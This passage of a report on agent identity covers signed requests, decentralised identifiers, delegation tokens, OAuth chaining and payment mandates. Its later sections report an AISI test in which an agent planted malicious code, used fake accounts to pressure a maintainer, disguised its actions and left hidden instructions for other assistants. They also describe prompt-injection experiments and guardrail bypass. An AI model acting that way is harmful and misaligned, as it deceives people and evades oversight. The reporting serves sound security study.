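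Web Bot Auth suits agents that visit ordinary websites. Suppose the purchasing agent needs to read prices in a web shop that blocks automated visitors. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its domain, and the agent signs part of each request, including the shop's name and an expiry time. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, proposed the method, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began using it to sign requests in 2025. The IETF set up a working group for it the same year. The signature usually identifies the company behind the agent, not the user or the instance, so thousands of customers may appear under one name. It also does not have to cover the body of a request, so an order needs its own signature.

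### Decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner creates from a key pair without asking a registry for permission. The name leads to a document that lists the owner's public keys and is often stored on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. A DID proves only that its owner holds the key. Other facts about the owner come from verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by outside issuers.

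Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built such a system for agents. An issuer first confirms who controls the agent. It then sends the agent a prompt and checks the answer for the claimed model's statistical watermark, tries the tools the agent lists, and runs standard tests of its abilities. The credential includes the test scores.

When two agents meet, the verifier sends a nonce, and the other agent signs it together with its credentials. The verifier looks up the agent's public key on the blockchain and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that every credential belongs to this agent, has not expired, and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own list. It can then set a small task that requires certain tools, to see whether those tools work at that moment. The two agents can also compare hashes of their conversation so far to find out whether one of them has lost part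 of it in a restart.

Each agent has two key pairs. The agent uses the operational key for daily work, and its owner keeps the administrative key elsewhere. If somebody steals the operational key, the owner can replace it without changing the agent's name.

The buyer still has to trust the issuers on its list, even though the paper's title calls the system "trustless". The security proof assumes that these issuers do their job correctly. An operator could also swap the model after getting its credential, a gap that Ramil and colleagues point out in similar systems. Xu and colleagues' verification steps include an expiry date but no list of revoked credentials, so a wrong credential could keep working until it expires.

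Xu and colleagues ran the system only on a test network. The full exchange between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, and authentication took up roughly half of that. That wait is acceptable before an order worth $48,193, but too long to repeat for every message.

### Revoking a stolen key

A thief can use a stolen key until the other side stops accepting it. Suppose a thief copies the key of the supplier's agent, and the supplier notices after two days and removes the key from its published list. A buyer that refreshes its copy of the list once a day could accept forged offers for up to three days.

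Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. SPIRE, the standard software for SPIFFE, issues certificates for one hour by default, so a key stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average. With a one-year certificate, the average would be six months. Short lifetimes don't help if the thief stays on the machine and collects each new certificate. Also, if the company's issuing server is down for much longer than an hour, all its agents' certificates expire.

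If someone steals a key that a thousand copies of an agent share, the operator must either revoke it and stop all thousand at once, or leave the thief with a working key for a few more hours while it prepares replacements. Giving each copy its own key lets the operator revoke only the stolen one.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends short-lived credentials that give an agent only the access it needs. It also wants each agent to have its own identifier, linked to the user or system that operates it, instead of using a person's password. If a customer gives an agent their password, a shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, and it can't prove later who placed an order. NIST considers the existing standards a good starting point for companies, but says work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

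NIST took up the subject in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). To choose the scope of a demonstration project, it asked the public how companies use agents and which risks worry them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. NIST intends to publish guidance and an online collection of resources, but companies that connect their agents now have to choose a design without them.

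### Central registry, domain or decentralised identifier

A central registry could inspect a company's documents before issuing it a name, and it would give everyone one place to look for revoked agents. But it could also refuse a legitimate company or charge high fees, and one break-in could affect every agent. Companies in different countries might not agree on who should run it.

Ramil and colleagues argue for decentralised identifiers because a central registry needs a registrar that everyone trusts, and it can't easily keep up with agents that operators copy and retire very quickly. This is a strong argument against registering every instance centrally, but a weaker one against domain names, because a company registers its domain once and can then name as many agents under it as it likes.

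Another advantage of domain names is that the buyer may already know the supplier's. But a domain can lapse and pass to a new owner, or an attacker can take it over. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider such a takeover worse than a newly registered fake, because the attacker inherits whatever trust other companies had placed in the domain.

No registrar can take away a decentralised identifier, and an agent can keep it when moving to another host. This is useful for an individual without a domain, or for a group of companies that don't want to depend on one registrar. However, the buyer can't learn anything about the company from the identifier, which is just a string of characters, and an owner who loses the administrative key may have nobody to ask for help. In AgentDID, one way for an issuer to confirm who controls an agent is to look for the owner's identifier on a website with a verified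 domain, which makes the decentralised name depend on a domain.

Domain-based names are the most practical choice for the sensor purchase because the buyer can check the domain against the one in the supplier's contract or invoices. Both companies can still use SPIFFE for the programs behind their own domains.

### What a thousand identities cost

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to look like many independent parties. A fraudster could use a thousand agents to praise a fake supplier, or return under a new name after each rejection. The table gives rough costs, assuming $10 a year for a domain.

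| Naming scheme | Cost of 1,000 identities | What the buyer can count instead |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Almost nothing within the fraudster's own trust domain | Trust domains |
| Agent cards and Web Bot Auth | $10,000 a year for separate domains, or $10 for one domain with 1,000 subdomains | Registered domains |
| AgentDID | About $880 | Credentials from issuers that check companies |
| Central registry that checks company documents | A real, fake or stolen company for each identity | Companies |

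Xu and colleagues estimate that an AgentDID registration costs $0.88, at average prices for the year to November 2025. Each registration took about 15 seconds, so a thousand in sequence would take a little over four hours. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

None of the cheaper schemes would deter a fraudster who wants the buyer's deposit of about $4,800, which would pay for 480 domains or more than 5,000 decentralised identifiers. In the earlier example, 45 attempts were usually enough to get a forgery past the detector. If the buyer blocked each sender after one rejection, every attempt would need a new identity, and 45 of them would cost the forger $450 in domains or about $40 in decentralised identifiers.

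Raising the price of names would also hurt honest operators, who need many names for copies of their own agents. The buyer's agent should instead count operators, treating a thousand agents under one domain as a single party. It can also limit what a fraudster could steal under a new name, for example by paying an unknown supplier only on delivery until it has completed several orders. A fraudster would then have to deliver real sensors under each name before getting a deposit.

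## Proving on whose authority an agent acts

A certificate can show a supplier that an order came from a manufacturer's purchasing agent, but not that the manufacturer allowed the agent to place orders. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that party may do. An agent can be authenticated without being authorised, like an employee who has a genuine badge but no right to sign contracts.

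South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make the main research case for having agents carry checkable proof of their principal's permission in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to try a new European supplier with a small order before it commits to 500 sensors. Its purchasing manager allows the agent to spend up to 5,000 euros with this supplier within 24 hours.

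### The trouble with a borrowed password

The manager could give the agent their password for the supplier's web shop. The shop's records would then show the agent's orders as the manager's. The agent could also do everything the manager can, such as spend 80,000 euros or change the delivery address. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, calls such an agent an over-privileged deputy, because anyone who takes it over gains the manager's full access.

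The opposite mistake is to check only the agent. If the shop checks whether the agent may place orders, but not on whose behalf, someone could trick the agent into charging an order to another customer's account. The shop has to check both that the agent may order and that its principal has a right to the account.

### What a delegation token contains

South and colleagues' design uses three signed records, or tokens. One describes the user and comes from the service where the user logs in. Another describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, contains hashes of the other two and states what the agent may do. The user signs it. For the trial order, it might look like this:

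| Field | Value | How the supplier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The manufacturer, represented by its purchasing manager | Knows whom to invoice |
| Agent | The purchasing agent and its public key | Checks that this agent signed the order |
| Action | Order and pay for sensors | Refuses other requests, such as a new delivery address |
| Supplier | The supplier's registered name | Rejects a token meant for someone else |
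| Limit | 5,000 euros in total | Compares it with the sum of all orders |
| Validity | 9:00 on 7 December to 9:00 on 8 December | Rejects later orders |
| Onward delegation | One further agent | Rejects longer chains |
| Revocation | A web address | Checks whether the manager has withdrawn the token |
| Signature | The purchasing manager's | Checks that nobody has altered the other fields |

The token names the principal and the agent separately, so the supplier's records show both. It is also tied to the agent's public key, so a stolen token is useless without the matching private key.

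A spending limit is harder to enforce than an expiry date, because someone has to track how much has been spent. If the limit is 5,000 euros and the agent sends two orders for 3,000 euros at the same moment, two of the supplier's servers may each find the limit unused and accept. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, solves this by reserving the amount before approving a payment, so only 2,000 euros remain for the second request. If the token covered several suppliers, none of them would see the others' orders, so a payment provider would have to track the total.

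The fields also have to be precise enough for ordinary software to check. An agent can act on "Buy decent sensors at a fair price", but software cannot enforce it as a limit. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate such instructions into exact rules for the user to review. They would base these rules mainly on resources, such as accounts and files, because resources are easier to list than tasks. Even if an agent were tricked, it could not reach anything outside the list.

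If the sensors cost 5,400 euros, the agent has to ask the manager for approval. Often it does this through a confirmation box in its own software, which the supplier can't verify. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early IETF draft in which the service receiving the request requires the approval instead. The supplier's server would refuse the order and return a signed description of it. The agent passes this on unchanged, the manager approves it through an authorisation server, and the agent gets a token for exactly that order. The manager might still approve the order without reading the description. South and colleagues warn that people who face too many such requests start approving them without looking.

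None of this helps if the agent still has the manager's password, since it can order through the web shop without showing a token. Reece's requirements for delegation assume that an agent has no such second route.

### Hiring a second agent

Suppose the purchasing agent then hires a negotiating agent from another company to agree a price and place the order. The purchasing agent keeps back 300 euros for shipping and signs a second grant.

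| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Purchasing manager | Purchasing agent |
| Given to | Purchasing agent | Negotiating agent |
| Limit | 5,000 euros | 4,700 euros |
| Supplier | The new supplier | The same |
| Valid until | 9:00 on 8 December | 17:00 on 7 December |
| Further agents allowed | 1 | 0 |

Each grant may narrow the authority given by the previous one but never widen it. If the first grant permits the set of actions *S*₁ and the second permits *S*₂, then *S*₂ must be a subset of *S*₁, and so on down the chain. Otherwise an agent could give a helper powers that the manager never granted.

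The negotiating agent sends both grants with its order. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that starts from the last grant and works back to the root. For this order, the supplier would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the negotiating agent signed the order, using the public key in the second grant.
2. It tests the signature on the second grant with the purchasing agent's key, which it finds in the first.
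3. It compares the two grants field by field, and rejects the chain if the second is wider anywhere.
4. It checks that both grants are in date and that nobody has revoked either of them.
5. It tests the signature on the first grant with the manager's key, which it must have reason to trust.
6. It compares the order with the second grant.

If any link fails, the whole chain is invalid. An order for 4,600 euros passes, but one for 4,900 fails even though the manager would have allowed it. *SentinelAgent* (2026) also requires each grant to contain the hash of the previous one, and the first grant to come from a human. The hash stops an agent from attaching its grant to a different one that permits more.

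Even if every grant is narrower than the one it came from, the total can exceed the original limit. The purchasing agent could hire two negotiating agents and give each a limit of 4,700 euros. Both grants would be narrower than the manager's, but together they would allow 9,400 euros. The supplier therefore also has to count all orders against the manager's grant. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of established delegation methods, which don't account for what a delegate has already done.

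Field-by-field comparison also requires a definition of "narrower". The meaning is obvious for amounts and times, but a program can't tell whether "measuring equipment" is narrower than "electronics" unless both companies use the same product categories. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that each industry needs its own definition.

The cryptography adds little overhead. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow by adding a block, without contacting the original issuer. Each block takes 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a test with real agents, the system added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried.

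### Why OAuth struggles after the first step

OAuth, the usual system for granting one online service limited access to another, works well for a single step. In an example from South and colleagues, a traveller lets an online calendar read an itinerary held by an airline. Once the traveller approves the request, the calendar gets a token that lets it read the itinerary and do nothing else. The airline can easily check this token because it already trusts the authorisation server and understands the terms the server uses.

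If the calendar passes the job to another agent, a server can use an extension called token exchange to issue a new token that lists everyone in the chain. But *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. The server may narrow that authority when it issues the new token, but an outside company often has to trust that it did. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that let every service along a chain trace the authority back to a person.

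A newer OAuth specification covers access between companies. The manufacturer's agent exchanges its token at the manufacturer's authorisation server for a short-lived grant, signed by that server and addressed to the supplier. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's authorisation server, which checks it and issues a token for the supplier's systems. In August, the specification was awaiting final publication as a proposed standard, according to *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026). The IETF lists several implementations, including the open-source login software Keycloak.

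This suits regular trading partners better than strangers, because the supplier must already have a reason to trust the manufacturer's server. Reece wants any company to be able to check a complete chain from an unfamiliar company without contacting it for each request. Contacting the manufacturer each time is slow, fails if its server is down, and lets the manufacturer know whenever its agent acts. The supplier would instead rely on a stored revocation list and refuse orders when the list is older than a set limit.

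Reece's document is an individual draft that sets out requirements but no solution. Among the many proposed solutions, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) would add a verifiable record of every delegation to the token. Minutes of a June meeting published by the IETF (2026) record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, and by August DeCock had seen a count of more than 70 drafts proposed to the OAuth group. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the early multi-step proposals broadly agree on preserving the chain and narrowing it at each step. They haven't settled how to describe a task so that both machines and users understand it.

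Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two groups met jointly at IETF 127, the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group and WIMSE, the group on identities for running programs, discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. A separate session called AUDIT dealt with tracing actions when agents work for users across several services. The IETF had declined an earlier request for that session in July. The sessions were about what to standardise and didn't settle it, so companies have nothing to deploy yet.

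### Signed payment mandates

Payments have moved faster, perhaps because the parties already agree on what an amount and a merchant are. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. In the version that *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, an open mandate sets limits and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If the manager isn't present when the agent buys, the trial order works like this:

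1. The manager reviews the limits and signs two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key. The screen for this step must run on ordinary code, because an AI model could misrepresent what the manager is signing.
2. The supplier signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, each containing a hash of that checkout.
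4. The payment provider compares the payment mandates with each other and, if the purchase is within the limits, releases the means of payment.
5. The supplier does the same with the mandates for the goods, takes the payment, and returns a signed receipt.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the manager allowed, what the supplier offered and what the agent accepted. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign the open mandates in place of the user, but the evidence is then weaker because the supplier must trust that the provider asked the user.

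AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. The agent has to follow this rule, but the specification treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a careful payment provider would check for reuse too. Mandates that one agent passes to another are outside the current specification, so AP2 doesn't yet cover the negotiating agent.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Mastercard contributed a related framework, and the FIDO Alliance is using both as a starting point for new specifications. Agents already shop for real customers, and Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) notes that Visa announced live transactions in July. These transactions don't necessarily come with signed mandates. In October,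 PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the body behind the chip card specifications, has published a draft framework to change this and is asking for comments.

### Credentials for agents and companies

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) applies beyond payments. The identity company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. A principal grants permission through a verifiable credential that states what the agent may do. Companies can start with their existing login systems and add decentralised identifiers, revocation and permanent audit records at higher levels. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) offers only early demonstrations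 as evidence of use, in which agents bought things for consumers. Member organisations were still refining the specification and building prototypes.

In all these designs, the supplier still has to check that the purchasing manager behind the first signature works for the manufacturer and may spend its money. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation, widely used in financial markets. The verifiable version, the vLEI, adds a chain of signed credentials to this code. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) is the root of trust and authorises issuers. An issuer checks the manufacturer and signs its credential, and the manufacturer can then have credentials issued to people in particular roles. The manager's grant of authority to the agent could be the next link in this chain.

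Organisations can already obtain vLEIs, but their use for agents is at an earlier stage. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) covers a GLEIF paper from September that explores using vLEIs for agents in payments.

### What a grant reveals about the principal

A detailed grant also reveals what a person wants. Flanagan compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information. But if every grant names the same person, companies could combine their records and learn what the person did, what they were trying to achieve and how much they could afford.

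Businesses have a similar problem. A supplier that sees a limit of 5,000 euros has little reason to offer the sensors for 4,600.

Selective disclosure lets the agent prove some fields of a grant without revealing the others. AP2 does this with a format called SD-JWT. The manufacturer's software combines each field with a different random number and hashes the result. The manufacturer then signs the list of hashes. To disclose a field, the agent sends its value and random number, and the recipient hashes them and looks for the result in the signed list. The random numbers keep the recipient from finding hidden values by hashing guesses.

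| Field | Hash in the signed list | Supplier sees it | Payment provider sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: the manufacturer | 8f1a | Yes | Yes |
| Manager's name | 27c0 | No | No |
| Permitted supplier | d93e | Yes | Yes |
| Limit: 5,000 euros | 4b76 | No | Yes |
| Valid until 9:00 on 8 December | 0ae5 | Yes | Yes |
| Project: an unannounced heat pump | c512 | No | No |

The supplier can now confirm that the manufacturer authorised this agent to buy from it today, and the payment provider checks that the price is within the limit. The manufacturer has to sign with a company key, since the manager's personal key would reveal the hidden name.

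Selective disclosure doesn't hide the order itself. The supplier still learns what the manufacturer bought and where to deliver it, and an airline still learns the traveller's route and any special assistance requested. A service can also refuse to deal with an agent that won't disclose more fields.

Hiding a name also doesn't stop companies from linking purchases. If an agent shows the same grant to ten shops, all ten see the same signature, hashes and public key, and can match their records. The principal can avoid this by issuing a new grant with a new key for each shop. Otsuka and colleagues also point to zero-knowledge proofs of a valid credential, which give two shops nothing to compare. These measures help less if the agent pays with the same card everywhere.

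A chain of grants also reveals the intermediaries, such as the manufacturer's negotiating service. DeCock describes a draft in which the sender's authorisation server removes internal details before a request leaves the company. The supplier then learns less, but it has to trust that server because it can no longer check each step itself.

Hiding a person completely would defeat one purpose of the grant, which is to establish who is responsible if something goes wrong. A consumer's agent could show a shop only that some verified adult had authorised the purchase, while the credential's issuer keeps the name and releases it in a dispute. The shop then can't track the customer, but the issuer may be able to, especially if shops contact it every time they check a credential.

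## What a verified agent can still do wrong

Suppose the supplier's agent passes every check described so far. Its certificate names the supplier, the hardware evidence matches the promised model, and a signed grant allows it to quote prices. These proofs establish where its messages come from but don't show how it will behave, so it can still offer sensors that don't exist, pass the buyer's budget to a rival, or follow an attacker's instructions.

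Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's emerging identity layer will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Flanagan similarly notes that knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether to allow it.

A signed statement of intent doesn't prove that an agent will behave well. Akamai, a company that protects websites, describes an agent credential that can include the agent's use case and intent. But a dishonest operator can sign a false statement, and an honest one stops being true once an attacker takes over the agent.

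### A hijacked agent with a valid key

Suppose a fraudster sends the supplier's agent an enquiry with a hidden instruction to direct all deposits to the fraudster's bank account. The agent puts that account number in its next offer to the manufacturer and signs the offer. The nonce is fresh, the certificate is in date, and the agent has permission to make offers. Hardware attestation also passes, because the weights and the program are unchanged and the instruction arrived as ordinary input.

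The signature makes the fraud more convincing. If every buyer rejects offers from unknown keys, fraudsters have more reason to take over an agent with a trusted key. The supplier could prevent this particular fraud by having its finance department sign the account number with a key that the agent can't use.

### A known model that nobody had attacked

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to do this by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The agent created several fake accounts and used them to pressure a project maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited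 its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had hijacked this agent, and AISI knew which model it was running. A perfect identity system would have shown the maintainer that the agent was a well-known model run by a British government institute.

The test conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, though agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. Agents acted outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, and nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

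In October, AISI (2026) followed up with an account of how the model's failure to respect its limits contributed to the incident. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the attack in a simulator. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope once they had added about four pieces. A buyer therefore can't find out how an agent will behave by asking it.

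The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
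| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because of obstacles it met or expected, so it might attempt one where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up output.

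### What proof of identity could have hindered

Proof of identity could have weakened the pressure on the maintainer. If GitHub had tied every account to a verified operator, the maintainer would have seen that all the accounts supporting the code belonged to one operator, and a new account would have shown the same operator. The maintainer could also have contacted AISI, which learned of the attack only when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

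The simulated runs suggest that obstacles to creating accounts matter. In one run where Mythos 5 gave up, it had failed to get an email account and couldn't pass GitHub's test for automated sign-ups. But these obstacles are unreliable, since the agent in the real incident got its accounts.

Verifying the agent's identity could not have made its code safe. Even if the agent had submitted the code from a single, correctly labelled account, the maintainer would still have had to review it. The agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants, and those instructions could work whatever name was on the account.

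A valid login may not show which agent is acting. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run, an agent published its GitHub credentials so that other agents could use them. According to AISI, later agents reused accounts left behind this way. A private key locked in hardware is harder to share than a password, but its holder can still sign messages for others.

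### Signed lies and untested weights

An operator can lie through an agent that works correctly. If the supplier records 500 sensors in its stock database but has none, testing the agent that offers them won't expose the lie, because the agent accurately reports what the database contains. As with the inspection report, the buyer needs a signature from someone independent of the supplier.

Even an honest operator may not know how an agent will behave if its weights haven't been tested. A hash can prove that the agent runs exactly the model it names, even if nobody has checked whether that model misleads buyers when a deal is about to fail.

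### An experiment with one layer after another

In November 2026, researchers tested how much each kind of check adds. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations for the attack tests and added four layers of protection in turn:

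- Identity requires the sender to sign each request with its own key.
- Trust requires a certificate from a recognised authority that is in date and that nobody has revoked.
- Attestation checks that the agent's model, tools and basic instructions match the approved versions.
- Policy applies fixed rules each time an agent reads from or writes to a database.

A fifth layer keeps a signed log but blocks nothing. The researchers tried 14 attacks on agents running five models, with five wordings of each attack and three repetitions, for 75 trials per attack at each stage. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed. Brackets mark values the researchers inferred from how the checks work, not measured.

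| Attack | No layers | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone tells an agent to ignore its role and take another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| A staff member requests a bulk export of private records | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| An impostor presents a certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
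| Someone resubmits an approval that an office has already processed | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| An agent reads notes that contain a hidden instruction | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone replaces the agent's search tool with a harmful one | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
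| A compromised partner sends material with hidden content | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| The sender uses an expired certificate | 54 | (54) | 100 | (100) | (100) |
| An authority vouches for an organisation that it doesn't own | 75 | (75) | 100 | (100) | (100) |
| Someone alters the agent's basic instructions | 27 | (27) | (27) | 100 | (100) |
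| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Without the three attacks that include inferred values, the average rises from 40% to 80%.

With no defence, 20% of the outsider's attempts failed, and only because the model happened to refuse. Once the system required proof of identity, all of them failed. But the instruction hidden in the notes failed about half the time, whichever layers of defence were in place. That rate varied widely between models. Two of the five never resisted the instruction, while another resisted it in 93% of trials.

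Some results moved by 10 to 25 points even though no layer targeted the attack. Nguyen and Husain treat these changes as noise, so identity probably didn't cause the rise from 44% to 61% for an agent told to ignore its role. They call the impostor's certificate "stolen", but their system wouldn't detect a certificate stolen together with its private key.

The layers hardly affected normal work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without them and 92% with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

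The experiment was simulated in a single process, so signatures never crossed a network. The attestation layer compared values inside the same program, without hardware evidence, so a dishonest machine owner could have falsified them. The agents ran on small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Five models decided by majority vote whether each attack had failed, and four of them were also being tested. In the runs with no layers or only identity, some trials may have counted an empty reply from a model. The large jumps are good evidence of which layer stops which attack, but the percentages don't predict how often attacks would fail in practice.

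### Proof that a safety filter ran

Attestation can also show whether an agent's answer went through a safety filter, or guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put the filter into an open-source program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. A TEE measures this program and then loads the developer's private agent into it. For each response, the TEE signs both the program's measurement and a hash of the request and response, so a buyer can check them without seeing the agent's private instructions.

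The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Verification detected every simulated attack, including changes to the filter's code and to the finished response. Generating responses and running the filters took 25–38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added about 100 milliseconds. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, though still only $0.192 an hour, mainly because the protected program needs more memory.

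Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful answers against it until one passes. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice along with a valid proof. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the filter, so they suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not code.

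The proof also depends on services outside the TEE. In the tests, the protected program called both Llama Guard and the agent's main model over the internet. The attestation showed which services the program was set up to call, but the buyer would have to trust those services to run the right models. Proof-of-guardrail is most useful against a developer who advertises a filter and then skips it.

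### Using identity after the harm

Supporters of identity checks can accept these limits and still argue that identity is most useful after something has gone wrong. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds its budget or reveals confidential information, knowing who was involved, what authority they had and what they did helps determine who should bear the cost. Biometric Update, a trade publication, suggests that a reputation system could let platforms flag agents that repeatedly misbehave. Akamai expects such systems to focus on who operates an agent and how it behaves over time.

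Excluding a compromised partner can work well once the victim knows whom to exclude. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, the trust layer stopped such a partner by refusing an organisation whose access had already ended. The share of failed attacks rose from 37% to 93%, but that result does not cover the period before anyone discovers the compromise.

Signed records can also help an auditor tell a dishonest supplier from one whose agent was hijacked. If an offer contains the wrong bank account, the agent's records may lead the auditor to a hidden instruction from an outsider. The buyer loses the deposit either way, but the supplier's responsibility may differ.

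Reputation and liability influence operators, not models. AISI had a reputation to protect and did not want to attack anyone, yet the incident still happened. AISI has since begun to tighten its controls on internet access. Accountability can make an operator more careful next time, but it can't stop an agent that is already creating fake accounts.

### When the agent is cheap to replace

Blocking an agent doesn't deter an owner who can easily replace it. Realeyes, which sells identity checks, says that 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, belonged to about 17,000 people. That is an average of about 88 agents per person, so blocking one would have had little effect on its owner.

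For a fraudster who cares only about money, cheating pays if

*G* > *p* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the probability of getting caught, and *L* is the loss that follows. Suppose the deposit is $4,800 and the probability is 50%. Getting caught must then cost more than $9,600 to deter the fraud. A fraudster who has to replace a $10 domain will cheat. An established supplier that would lose ten later orders, each with a profit of $3,000, has an expected loss of $15,000 and will not.

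Reputation should therefore belong to something hard to replace, usually a company or a person. On Moltbook, that would have meant blocking some of the 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents instead of chasing the agents themselves. A supplier with no reputation yet could deposit $10,000 with a neutral third party, which would pay the buyer if the supplier cheated.

A supplier can also build a good reputation by completing several small orders honestly, then disappear with a large deposit, so the buyer should keep each deposit below what the supplier would expect to lose by cheating. Liability has limits too, because a company without assets can't pay damages, and suing a foreign supplier over $4,800 may cost more than the buyer could recover.

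If an outsider hijacked the supplier's agent, the certificates don't name the outsider. Blocking the supplier protects the buyer, but it punishes the supplier, who is also a victim, and leaves the attacker free to hijack other agents.

### Which checks on behaviour to add

One safeguard is to limit what an agent can do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training can make harmful actions less likely but can't rule them out, so it favours fixed rules outside the model. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends checking an agent's evidence and then limiting its action with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits still work if a hijacked agent ignores its permission.

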